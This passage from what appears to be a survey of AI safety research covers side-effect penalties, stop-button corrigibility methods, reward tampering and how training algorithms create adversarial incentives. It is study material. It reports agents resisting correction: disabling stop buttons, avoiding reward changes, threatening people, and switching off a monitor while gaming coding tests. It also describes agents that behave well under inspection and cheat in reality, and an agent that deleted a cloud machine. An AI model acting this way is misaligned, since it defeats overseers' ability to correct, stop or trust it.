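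The inaction baseline avoids this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates another, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized at every later step for the intact vase, which is a deviation from the baseline. To avoid this penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a recommender that had corrected a user's false belief in a cold remedy would have a reason to restore the belief.

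Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized once for each action, when it acts. Putting a rescued vase back on the belt would not undo the penalty for rescuing it, so the agent leaves it where it is. However, comparing only the state right after an action with the state right after doing nothing misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, its fall is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing after the action, and compare this with what would happen if it had skipped the action too.

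This still doesn't help when doing nothing is itself harmful. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. Similarly, if a video site would automatically play a clip that shifts the viewer's opinion, the recommender can choose an equally influential clip without penalty. Following the road would be a better default for the car, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

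Turner and colleagues compared versions of their penalty in five grid worlds. Only the version that combined stepwise inaction, simulated delayed effects and a penalty for any change in ability succeeded in all five. The agent stopped a moving pallet it should have left alone when the penalty used the starting-state baseline, and it put the rescued vase back when the penalty used the inaction baseline. These worlds were only a few squares wide, and the successful agent had a perfect model of them. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that exact relative reachability is impractical in anything more complex.

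### Penalties for language-model agents

Language-model agents can do irreversible damage without gaining anything from it. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports tests in which GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine while working on tasks in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Removing an incentive would not prevent a mistake like this.

Several recent proposals classify an agent's tools by their effects instead of calculating which states the agent could still reach. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) assigns a risk penalty of 0 to reading, 1 to reversible changes such as moving a file, and 4 to irreversible actions such as sending an email or transferring money. The gap between 1 and 4 is meant to make an agent prefer a short series of reversible steps to one irreversible step. *POLAR* (2026) scores each tool call by how far a later action could undo it or compensate for it. The score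 falls as the loss remaining after compensation grows, and it is zero for an action that irreversibly uses something up.

Overman and Bayati keep the structure of attainable utility preservation but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseer models. Each overseer rates every possible action and a safe default action. The penalty for an action is the sum, across overseers, of the absolute difference between its rating and the default's, so an action can be penalized even if the overseers rate it better than the default.

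The method adjusts the penalty weight while the agent works. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations, α, and a step size, η. After each action, the weight increases by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. Suppose the two-post recommender uses these settings and starts from a weight of zero, and each showing of the shifting post counts as a violation. It shows that post twice, which takes the weight to 0.18, above the threshold of 0.17. It soon settles into showing the post once in every ten choices.

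Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that records ethical violations such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Method | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safest action every time | 0.0% | 35.0 |
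| Penalty, 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Penalty, 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Penalty, 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the penalty reduced violations by about two fifths with no visible loss of reward. Stricter targets reduced reward. The violation counts came from separate calls to Sonnet 4.5. The safest action was defined as the one with the fewest violations, so the 0% in the first row is not an independent finding.

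The penalty's weight in this test started at zero and rose only after violations, so the agent had to do some harm before the penalty restrained it. Overman and Bayati say that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, for which they recommend also monitoring individual actions. A 10% rate might be acceptable for minor lies in a game, but it would not be for deleted servers.

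Penalties during training have a different weakness, since an agent can avoid them by doing nothing. Turner and colleagues' agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, but this also ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable and incurred a penalty equal to the penalty weight. When the weight was above 1, the agent never reached its goal. *RLVP* (2026) calls this kind of failure an "inaction trap". It recommends penalising only specific actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command, and combining the penalty with credit for doing the right thing and demonstrations of acceptable behaviour. Without these additions, the penalty did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and behaved well.

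Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, also found that good examples mattered most. They trained small models to use office tools and to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action, including sending an email, since the recipients will have read it. Good examples raised one model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task. Further training against bad actions added nothing beyond what more good examples achieved. The models asked for confirmation much less often when using unfamiliar tools, apparently because they had linked asking to the tools' names rather than their effects.

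### Choosing between the two methods

When an agent gains nothing from a harm, as with the deleted virtual machine or a broken vase, removing an incentive cannot prevent it. The right kind of remedy is a penalty or, if a program can recognise the action in advance, a requirement that the agent ask for confirmation.

Removing the incentive works better than penalizing changes when something is hard to damage by accident, especially if some changes to it are good. This may be true of many factual beliefs. When the remedy user reads the accurate article about the trial, his interest in the remedy falls from 0.6 to 0.1. A penalty with a weight of 0.2 subtracts 0.1 clicks from the recommender's score for showing this article, the same as for a false article with an equally large effect. This gives the recommender an incentive to withhold the accurate article, which it would not have if it were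 indifferent to his beliefs.

Preventing some harms takes both a path-specific objective and a penalty, because these harms benefit the agent and also happen by accident. In Farquhar and colleagues' ice-cream example, pushing the person into the river gains the agent 9 points, so a penalty alone must exceed 9 to prevent it. If the designer underestimates the benefit and sets the penalty lower, the agent still pushes the person. Under the path-specific objective, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so even a tiny penalty is enough.

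Radicalising posts may be another such case if they are popular in themselves and also make users click more later. Suppose the post with a click probability of 0.55 brings another 0.5 clicks by changing the user's opinion. A penalty alone would need a weight above (0.05 + 0.5)/0.3, or about 1.83. The penalty on the accurate article about the remedy would then be 0.92 clicks, more than the 0.6 it can bring from that user, so the recommender would never show it to him. If the designer first removes the incentive to change opinions, a weight just above 0.17 is enough, and the penalty on the article is about 0.08 clicks.

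## Stop buttons and changed goals

If a recommender turns out to be radicalising its users, its operators will want to switch it off or change its reward. A recommender that plans far enough ahead has a reason to prevent both, because either would leave it with fewer clicks or none. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and treats shutdown and a change of goal as much the same thing, since changing an agent's goal is like shutting it down and starting a different agent in its place.

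In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called agents "corrigible" if they tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off. Thornley later posed a narrower problem, in which an agent should shut down when someone presses a button and should not try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that the agent not try to cause the press, because encouraging a shutdown may be desirable when the agent's own actions would lead to a catastrophe.

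Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 4 if someone stops it, which will happen with probability 0.5 unless it disables its stop button. Disabling the button reduces its reward by 1. The agent's expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables it, so it disables the button.

### Compensation for a stop

Suppose the designer gives the agent an extra 6 whenever someone stops it. If the agent leaves the button alone, it then expects 10 whether or not it is stopped. Disabling the button is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

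If the agent can also pay 1 to make sure that someone presses the button, a compensation below 4 still leads it to disable the button, and one above 8 leads it to get itself stopped. If it can do either for free, only a compensation of exactly 6 removes both incentives.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, gives a general formula for the right amount. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment when the button is or isn't pressed. Let U₁ be the agent's expected utility in those where someone presses it, and U₀ its expected utility in those where nobody does. In the first group, the designer replaces the utility u of each world with

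v = u − U₁ + U₀,

and leaves u unchanged everywhere else. The average of v after a press is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, the same as without a press. Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before the event then do not depend on how likely the event is.

The correction depends on the history, so the agent can't exploit it by changing what happens after a stop. Suppose the agent could spend 1 in advance to raise its reward after a stop from 4 to 9. With a fixed compensation of 6, it would end up with 14 if someone stopped it and 9 if not. The average of 11.5 is better than the 10 it would get without spending, so it would spend the money. Under Armstrong's formula, the compensation would shrink to 1 and both outcomes would be worth 9, so the agent would keep its money. Only U₀ affects the agent's choices, so it plans as though nobody will press the button, and its reference world is one without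 a stop.

Armstrong's scenario is a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign that it is turning against people. Nobody understands the system's utility function well enough to work out how much it would gain by turning against people, but nobody needs to, because the formula uses the system's own estimates. A system that values being blown up as much as succeeding has nothing to gain by seizing the explosives first. It may still turn against people, but it would most likely follow a simpler plan that leaves the detonator in human hands.

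Armstrong recommends tying the explosives to a physically random event, such as a quantum measurement. If the system could work out that the explosives were certain to go off, U₀ would be an average over impossible worlds, and computing it would mean dividing zero by zero. A system might also rewrite its own utility function. It has no obvious reason to drop the correction, but it might acquire one, for instance if another agent threatened to destroy any system that had it. The system might also increase the value it places on turning against people in situations that the correction does not cover.

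### The robot at the door

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extend this idea to agents whose reward should depend on an event without giving them a reason to cause it. Their example is a robot at a concert venue that decides who gets an adult wristband at the door and later serves drinks at the bar.

Half of the visitors are adults and half are children, and each appears to be in the correct group with probability 2/3. The robot can give a wristband, withhold it or ask for identification, which loses it 1 point. Staff then check a random 1% of visitors, correct any mistakes and take 1 point from the robot for each. At the bar, the robot gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It averages about 0.50 points per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look adult and 0.99 if it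 gives them to everyone, so it gives children wristbands in order to sell them drinks.

One remedy, the policy counterfactual, makes the drinks reward depend on whether a visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for identification. That depends on whether the visitor is an adult, which the robot can't change, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are adults. The same remedy would work poorly for a stop button, because an agent that obeyed only the presses that would have happened under a harmless default policy would ignore a press provoked by its own bad behaviour. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore reject this method for events that need to give people actual control.

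Under their causal counterfactual, the agent's behaviour still depends on the real event. The drinks reward now applies only to visitors whom staff have checked, and is positive for adults and negative for children. The robot can't influence whom staff check or tell when a visitor hasn't been checked, so it treats every visitor as though they had been. For a stop button, the designer could use two rare random events, one that presses the button and one that blocks it, and reward the agent only when one of them occurs. An agent that found the button pressed would then act as though the random press had happened, and stop. It would gain nothing by interfering with the button beforehand, because chance decides whether the button is pressed in every case where the agent can be rewarded.

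A third method, effective disbelief, gives the robot a constant score for any visitor whom staff don't check. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent scored this way makes the same choices as one that is certain of a check, as long as it can't influence whether the check happens. They compare the agent to a gambler whose bets are void whenever a coin lands heads. The gambler will bet on tails at any odds, just like someone who believes the coin can only land tails. The robot therefore chooses as if every visitor will be checked, in which case giving a wristband to a visitor who looks too young scores −1/3 on average and withholding it scores 0. The designer creates a reference world by changing only the reward, and the robot's beliefs about the staff remain accurate.

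For an agent that has to switch from one reward function, R, to another, R′, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a corrective reward. At the moment of the change, the agent receives

C = V\*(R) − V(R′),

where V\*(R) is the most it could have expected under the old function and V(R′) is what it expects under the new one. In the stop-button case, C is 10 − 4 = 6. The agent does what is best for R until the change and what is best for R′ afterwards. The robot therefore goes by appearance at the door, because the correction cancels anything that extra wristbands would earn at the bar, and then serves whoever is wearing one.

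They warn that this correction is not stable, since an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than all of V(R′), which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction. They had in mind a change at a fixed time, and when the stop is uncertain, this repair brings back a little of the original problem. If the designer subtracts only 99% of V(R′), C becomes 10 − 0.99 × 4 = 6.04. The agent then expects 10.04 if someone stops it and 10 if not, so it would give up as much as 0.02 of expected reward to get itself stopped.

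### No reason to keep the button working

An agent that gains nothing by breaking its stop button has no incentive to maintain it either. If the button fails by accident, the compensated agent still expects 10. Repairing the button would use up 0.1 and leave the agent with 9.9, so it leaves the button broken. If it can dismantle the button without losing anything, and the wires are worth 0.1 to it as scrap, it expects 10.1 from dismantling the button and does so.

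As with the person on the path to the ice-cream, a small penalty is enough once compensation has removed the incentive. Any penalty above 0.1 protects the button, whereas without compensation it would have to exceed 3.1. However, the penalty gives the agent no reason to point out a fault that its operators have missed, or to tell them something that would make them want to stop it. The agent also doesn't prepare to be stopped, because it plans as though that will never happen. A surgical robot of this kind would not arrange an operation so that someone could safely interrupt it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that indifference falls short of corrigibility, in which an agent actively helps people to guide it towards better rewards.

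The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, gives an agent a positive reason to accept a shutdown. The agent is trying to serve a person but is uncertain what the person wants, so a request to stop is evidence that stopping is best. It can also benefit from having a button that works. Hudson objects that the result assumes the agent is already trying to serve the person, and building such an agent is a difficult open problem. He‌ also objects that the result doesn't always hold when each side knows only part of the situation.

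### Planning without a button

Holtman gets the agent to leave the button alone without giving it any extra reward. His agent plans in one model, the planning world, and acts in another, the learning world. A learning algorithm uses the agent's record of its observations to produce a function that predicts the next state from the present state and the agent's action. At every step, the agent uses this function to build a new planning world that starts from the present state.

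The learning world of the stop-button agent contains a switch with two settings, "go" and "stop". When someone presses the button, a rule outside the planner moves the switch to "stop", and from then on the agent does nothing. The planning world has no switch, so people in it can still press the button, but the agent keeps acting. In the small case, leaving the button alone is therefore worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9.

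Two other mechanisms can move the switch to "stop". One is a time limit, in case the people in charge become unable to act. The other activates when the utility the agent expects in its planning world exceeds a set maximum. Holtman intends this to protect against an agent whose power grows too quickly for anyone to press the button in time. The planning world omits both mechanisms, so the agent has no direct reason to evade them either.

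In Holtman's account, only the planner has the reward function, and nothing blocks the planner from pursuing that reward. The machine in the learning world carries out what the planner chooses. Holtman therefore argues that expecting a sufficiently intelligent agent to remove the button because it blocks the agent's reward confuses the two worlds. The machine could also be described as pursuing a reward, but only if it got points for doing exactly what it does anyway.

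The design removes the *direct* incentive to control the button, which comes from the button's effect on the agent's later actions. It doesn't remove *indirect* incentives, which come from the button's effects on everything else. Holtman imagines an agent that makes paperclips and considers threatening to kill people unless they help. The button does nothing in the planning world, but the people there are modelled on real people, who are more likely to give in if they can't reach the button. Blocking access to it would therefore still produce more paperclips.

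Whether the agent takes this path depends on its estimated chance of success. If its model predicts that the people overseeing it will always reach the button first, it has no reason to try. If the threat looks almost certain to succeed, the expected utility may exceed the maximum, which would stop the agent before it acts. A plan that is worth trying but has an expected utility below the maximum would escape both safeguards. The agent may also damage the button because its learned model is wrong, or because it tries random actions to learn. Holtman doesn't think any design can eliminate these risks, and recommends several independent safety mechanisms.

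### A reward that people can rewrite

Stopping an agent is a crude form of correction if the only thing wrong with it is its reward function. Holtman also describes an agent with an input terminal through which its owners can send a new reward function. They might begin by rewarding the agent for the number of smiling people in the world, discover that it is drugging people to make them smile, and then change the reward function to count only people who are not on such drugs.

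Without further precautions, the agent has an incentive to tamper with the terminal. Suppose the current function gives 1 point per paperclip, and the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the time to type in a function that gives 10^10000 points per step regardless of what happens. If later steps are scored by the function then in the terminal, typing in the new function earns far more points. The agent would even start a fight for control of the terminal if it had only a 1% chance of winning.

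An obvious fix is to score all future steps by the reward function in force now. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces this principle to Jürgen Schmidhuber and calls it current-RF (reward function) optimisation. The huge reward no longer attracts the agent, because the present function counts paperclips and typing makes none.

But the agent must also predict how it will behave after its reward function changes, and it can do this in two ways. A "TI-considering" agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) expects its later self to pursue whatever reward function it has then. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though its later self will still pursue the present one. Suppose an agent gathers 10 rocks a day and has two days left. Tonight its user will change its reward so that it gathers only diamonds tomorrow. The agent can avoid the user by giving up 2 of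 today's rocks.

| Agent, scoring both days in rocks | Lets the user make the change | Avoids the user |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the change into account | 10 + 0 = 10 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| Ignores the change | 10 + 10 = 20 | 8 + 10 = 18 |

The TI-considering agent, which has the more accurate forecast, resists correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. In the paper's rocks-and-diamonds example, the optimal TI-considering agent avoids both the user and the parameters of its reward function, and keeps gathering rocks.

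An agent that ignores a future change to its reward will accept the change but plan badly for it. For example, if it expects to gather rocks tomorrow, it may spend today digging a pit that is useful only once finished, then abandon the pit half dug when its reward changes.

Holtman's safer terminal agent ignores changes in this way. At every step of its planning world, both the rewards and the agent's choices depend on the function the terminal contains now. He had earlier built an agent with exactly the same behaviour by adding a balancing term to its reward, as in the indifference methods. He prefers the version with two worlds because its diagram clearly shows that the terminal's future signal has no effect on the planned reward.

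The agent is indifferent only to the signal, though, so it could still take the terminal apart for its metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the paperclip factory and keeping scrap and spare parts closer by, so that taking the terminal apart is never the easiest way to get materials. Another problem is that the terminal doesn't work in the planning world, and in one of Holtman's earlier simulations the people there physically attack the agent because of it. An agent that expects such an attack may behave oddly towards real people, who have no reason to attack it.

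### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's transformation changes almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. It first gives the agent an effective way to refuse updates without giving anything up, which designers would normally withhold. Every action then has two versions, one in which the agent refuses any update sent while it carries out the action and one in which it accepts.

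1. For each action, the agent predicts the total reward it would get under its original goal if it took that action, refused updates and went on pursuing the original goal.
2. The agent's reward for choosing the action is this prediction, whether it actually refuses or accepts.
3. If it accepts, it also receives a small bonus, δ.
4. It receives all this as soon as it has chosen, before it acts, and later rewards don't count.

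As a formula, the reward for an action a in state s is

Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts, and Q(s, a with refusal) if it refuses,

where Q is the prediction from the first step.

In the small case with the stop button, a δ of 0.5 gives these values:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone and refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
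| Leave the button alone and accept | 7 | 10.5 |
| Disable the button and refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button and accept | 9 | 9.5 |

Because the agent can refuse a stop request without losing points, disabling the button would waste 1 point, even by the original goal. The transformation then makes the agent accept instead of refuse, without changing how it ranks the button against its other options. Any positive bonus will do this. The bonus gives the agent no reason to provoke a stop, because the agent receives it for being willing to accept, whether or not anyone sends a request.

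Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if it knew that updates sent through the designated channel would have no effect on its goal. The main theorem is that the transformed goal has this property and does not reduce performance, which is compared only until someone first requests an update. In the small case, the transformed agent gets 10 if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does. The missing 6 doesn't count as a loss, because the designers wanted the agent to give it up.

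The agent gets its reward before it acts, so it loses nothing if someone overrides an action halfway through. For the same reason, an agent that has come to value the reward signal itself can't gain by tampering with the signal during the action.

### What the transformation assumes

The theorem covers agents that don't value having one goal rather than another for its own sake. An agent that values its own survival for its own sake would keep that value after the transformation. The claim about performance also requires that two agents that take the same action get the same results even if their goals differ. This requirement fails when other people know an agent's goal and react to it. Hudson expects such reactions to favour the transformed agent, because people are more willing to cooperate with a machine they can correct.

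The agent must lose nothing by refusing a request. Suppose it lost 4 each time it refused. A request would come half the time, so leaving the button alone and refusing would be worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8. Disabling the button would still be worth 9, because no request could then arrive, so the transformed agent would disable it. Every other way of blocking an update must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or it will have no reason to avoid it. The scrap wires break this condition, because if dismantling the button brings in 0.1, it is worth more than leaving the button alone both before and after the transformation. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block a shutdown as a side effect, and suggests combining the method with incentives for cautious behaviour, such as the penalty of Turner and colleagues.

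In practice, a neural network has to learn the predictions. When nobody sends an update, accepting and refusing have the same result, so the network can learn from accepted actions. To learn what refusing does when someone sends an update, it must sometimes see refusals take effect, and Hudson suggests allowing this with a small probability. The part of the network that makes the predictions might also influence the choice of action to make outcomes easier to predict, much as a recommender can make its users more predictable. To prevent this, Hudson proposes having two predictors compete, so that neither gains from steering the choice.

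A corrigible agent might still build an incorrigible one. Hudson extends the transformation by adding a penalty for doing so and by letting the agent refuse updates to its creations as well as to itself. The proof assumes we know which actions create incorrigible agents, but nobody can yet list them all.

### The experiments

Hudson tested the transformation in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent earns 32 points for reaching a target, but has to cross two tiles that each shut it down with probability 0.9. One tile represents the designated channel for shutdown requests and the other represents an unauthorised channel. Each tile has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the unauthorised tile, leave the designated tile alone and accept any shutdown that tile triggers. The table gives the results of 64 training runs for the version in which both tiles were active.

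| Training method | Disabled the designated channel | Refused shutdown | Accepted shutdown | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 11% | 78% | 6% | 88% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 11% | 78% | 6% | 86% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 11% | 75% | 9% | 86% |
| No ability to refuse | 63% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 3% | 0% | 89% | 11% |

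The tile sends a request 90% of the time, so an acceptance rate of 89% is about as high as one could expect. The most informative comparison is with the agents that couldn't refuse, which learned to disable the channel instead. The failure of the extra rewards is weaker evidence, because all the agents were first trained on good routes in which they refused shutdown, and some of the refusals may be a habit that the later training was too short to break. In theory, an agent offered 128 points for shutting down should have kept stepping on the tile until a request came, but none learned to.

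In the second world, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. Agents with ordinary rewards refused the update about 95% of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse avoided the supervised fruit, and picked fewer ripe fruits as a result. The transformed agents accepted the update between 95% and 98% of the time. Agents given a large reward for being updated accepted 96% of the time when fruit was plentiful, but only 74% when it was scarce.

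Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, describing the transformed goal in their prompts rather than training them on the transformed reward. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would stop them if it detected this. Two of the three usually switched the monitor off when they could, but they almost never did under the transformed goal. The description of that goal included leaving the monitor on, so the result may mainly show that the models followed an instruction.

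### How it differs from the older methods

In the small case, Armstrong's compensation, Holtman's planning world and Hudson's transformation all lead the agent to compare 10 with 9, because each scores the options as though the correction will not take effect. Compensation requires estimates of both what the agent will get after a stop and what it would have got without one. Hudson's method needs only the value of each action with a refusal, so it never uses the 4. Holtman's agent needs an explicit world model so that the designer can remove the button from it, whereas Hudson's can learn its predictions by trial and error.

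Hudson objects that some earlier designs, including one Holtman published in 2020, work only if the agent's model leaves out the agent itself or the shutdown signal. The transformation has no such restriction, so it also applies to agents that know they exist and know that people can change them.

Hudson's design relies more on training than Holtman's. In Holtman's design, a rule outside the planner stops the agent whatever the planner prefers, whereas Hudson's agent can refuse and has to learn not to. If training fails to instil the preference for accepting, the designers have given the agent an easy way to resist them. Hudson argues that the danger is limited because the transformed goal never depends on the future, and a network may well need specific training before it acquires a goal that does. Hudson does not claim to know how real networks develop.

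An agent that accepts every update from the designated channel will also accept a bad one. Hudson notes that whoever controls the channel could change an agent's goal from one that benefits society to one that serves private interests. The agent has no incentive to tell good updates from bad ones, so limits on who may send updates, and which ones, should come from regulators, oversight bodies or the companies' own commitments.

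## How the training method decides which incentives are learned

Armstrong, Holtman and Hudson each change an agent's reward or its model so that it leaves its stop button alone. When an agent learns by trial and error, the choice of learning algorithm can have the same effect without any change to the reward.

Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa both estimate how much reward each action will bring. After each step, they move the estimate for the latest action towards the reward just received plus the value of the new situation. Q-learning sets that value to its estimate for the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses its estimate for the action the agent actually performs there.

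In the small stop-button case, an agent gets 10 if it keeps running and 4 if someone stops it, which happens half the time unless it disables the button. Disabling the button reduces its reward by 1. Suppose a stopped agent has to stand still instead of working. If the agent leaves the button alone, Q-learning assigns the next situation a value of 10, because working is the best action available. Sarsa assigns it a value of 7, because the agent gets to work only half the time. Both methods assign disabling the button a value of 9. The Q-learning agent therefore leaves the button alone and the Sarsa agent disables it, although they have the same reward in the same world.

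### Actions that someone else can change

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, explain this difference with a general model. The usual model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, rules for how each action changes the state, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. Langlois and Everitt add a function

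P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s if its policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. If nothing interferes, P_A is simply the probability with which the policy picks a. If the policy is always to work and an operator stops the agent half the time, P_A is 0.5 for working and 0.5 for standing still. The function can also describe a filter that blocks dangerous actions, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the agent's whole policy before letting it act.

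An agent that loses reward through such modifications could avoid them in two ways. It could change the state of the world, such as by disabling a button or hiding from its supervisor. It could also adjust its own policy to avoid triggering them, such as by appearing harmless under inspection. Langlois and Everitt call the reason for the first an adversarial state incentive and the reason for the second an adversarial policy incentive. In an earlier experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, an agent learned to fool the filter that screened its actions.

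Sarsa has two versions in this model. "Empirical Sarsa", used in the example above, uses the action that the agent carries out after any modification, while "virtual Sarsa" uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not the agent carries it out. Langlois and Everitt compare both with Q-learning and with evolution strategies, which try out many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward.

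| Algorithm | What it uses to judge an action or policy | Adversarial state incentive | Adversarial policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available next | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | The next action its policy picks | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action it carries out | Possible | No |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of the whole policy | Possible | Possible |

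The result for Q-learning follows from the equation that its estimates satisfy once learning is complete:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions a′. P_A does not appear in the equation, so the solution is the same as in a world without modifications. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to this solution with probability 1 if the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa also converges to it, provided that the agent gradually settles on the actions with the highest estimates. Both algorithms therefore produce an incentive-following agent. Its reference world is the real world without modifications, and no designer has to build a model of it.

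The theorem no longer applies if a modification stops the agent from trying every action. For example, if a filter always blocks a certain action, the agent never carries it out, and its estimate for that action never improves.

Empirical Sarsa predicts later modifications correctly but chooses its present action as though that action would not be modified. It therefore has an incentive to avoid states where a supervisor will interfere, but none to disguise what it is doing now. Its equations sometimes have no solution, but when one exists, the algorithm converges to it under similar conditions.

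*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016), is the forerunner of these results. It studies interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. According to Langlois and Everitt, the paper showed that Q-learning ignores such interruptions but ordinary Sarsa does not, and it modified Sarsa to ignore them too. Hudson objects, as with Holtman's 2020 design, that if "stopped" is one of the agent's states, Q-learning will give it a low value and learn to avoid it like any other bad outcome.

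Jan Leike and colleagues suggested that Q-learning ignores modifications because it is "off-policy", meaning that it learns about a different policy from the one it follows. Virtual Sarsa counts against this explanation because it learns about the policy it follows and also ignores modifications.

### Honest in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a task that an agent can do in a simulation or in reality. The agent chooses which, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 point more in each. If the agent is about to act in reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw during this check, the agent has to abort the real task and earns −3.

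All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

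An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task everywhere would average 1.8. Evolution strategies score higher by producing an agent that behaves well in the simulation and cheats in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their poor scores, because the supervisor keeps catching these agents and so discovers the flaw in the reward.

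Ignoring modifications is not always desirable. In another test, an agent can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random and it struggles to reach its goal. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa drank the whisky. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies avoided it, but in a separate test they disabled an off switch that the other agents left alone.

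A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing what the algorithm records. If the algorithm records the action the agent chose instead of the one it carried out, Q-learning treats drunkenness as part of how the world works and learns to stay sober. This requires the modification to depend only on the state and the policy's choice in that state, so it would not work for a supervisor who examines the whole policy.

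### An outer loop that finds the incentive

The choice of algorithm can also introduce an incentive that the designers meant to exclude. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. In the standard game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

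| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises reward by 0.5 in the present round but lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. A learner that considers only its immediate reward should defect, and in this test that is the desired behaviour. A learner that cooperates is giving up reward now to put itself in a better position later, as a recommender would if it showed someone unpopular posts to change their tastes.

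A simple learner trained on immediate rewards passed the test almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that replaced the worst learners with copies of the best. Each learner still had the same reward and considered only the present round. But habitual cooperators earned about 0 and habitual defectors about −0.5, so the outer loop copied the cooperators. Large groups often learned to cooperate, especially when the copying was frequent.

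Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop made copies after every round, so that each selection depended on only one reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be in the better position, and the outer loop credits its policy for this.

One test of this used Q-learning with immediate rewards only and no outer loop. If the agent's previous move were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, defecting would earn an average of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly gets −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, which can make its reward estimates for the two moves almost equal. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning, which ignores stop buttons, had therefore picked up an incentive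 that its designers believed they had hidden from it.

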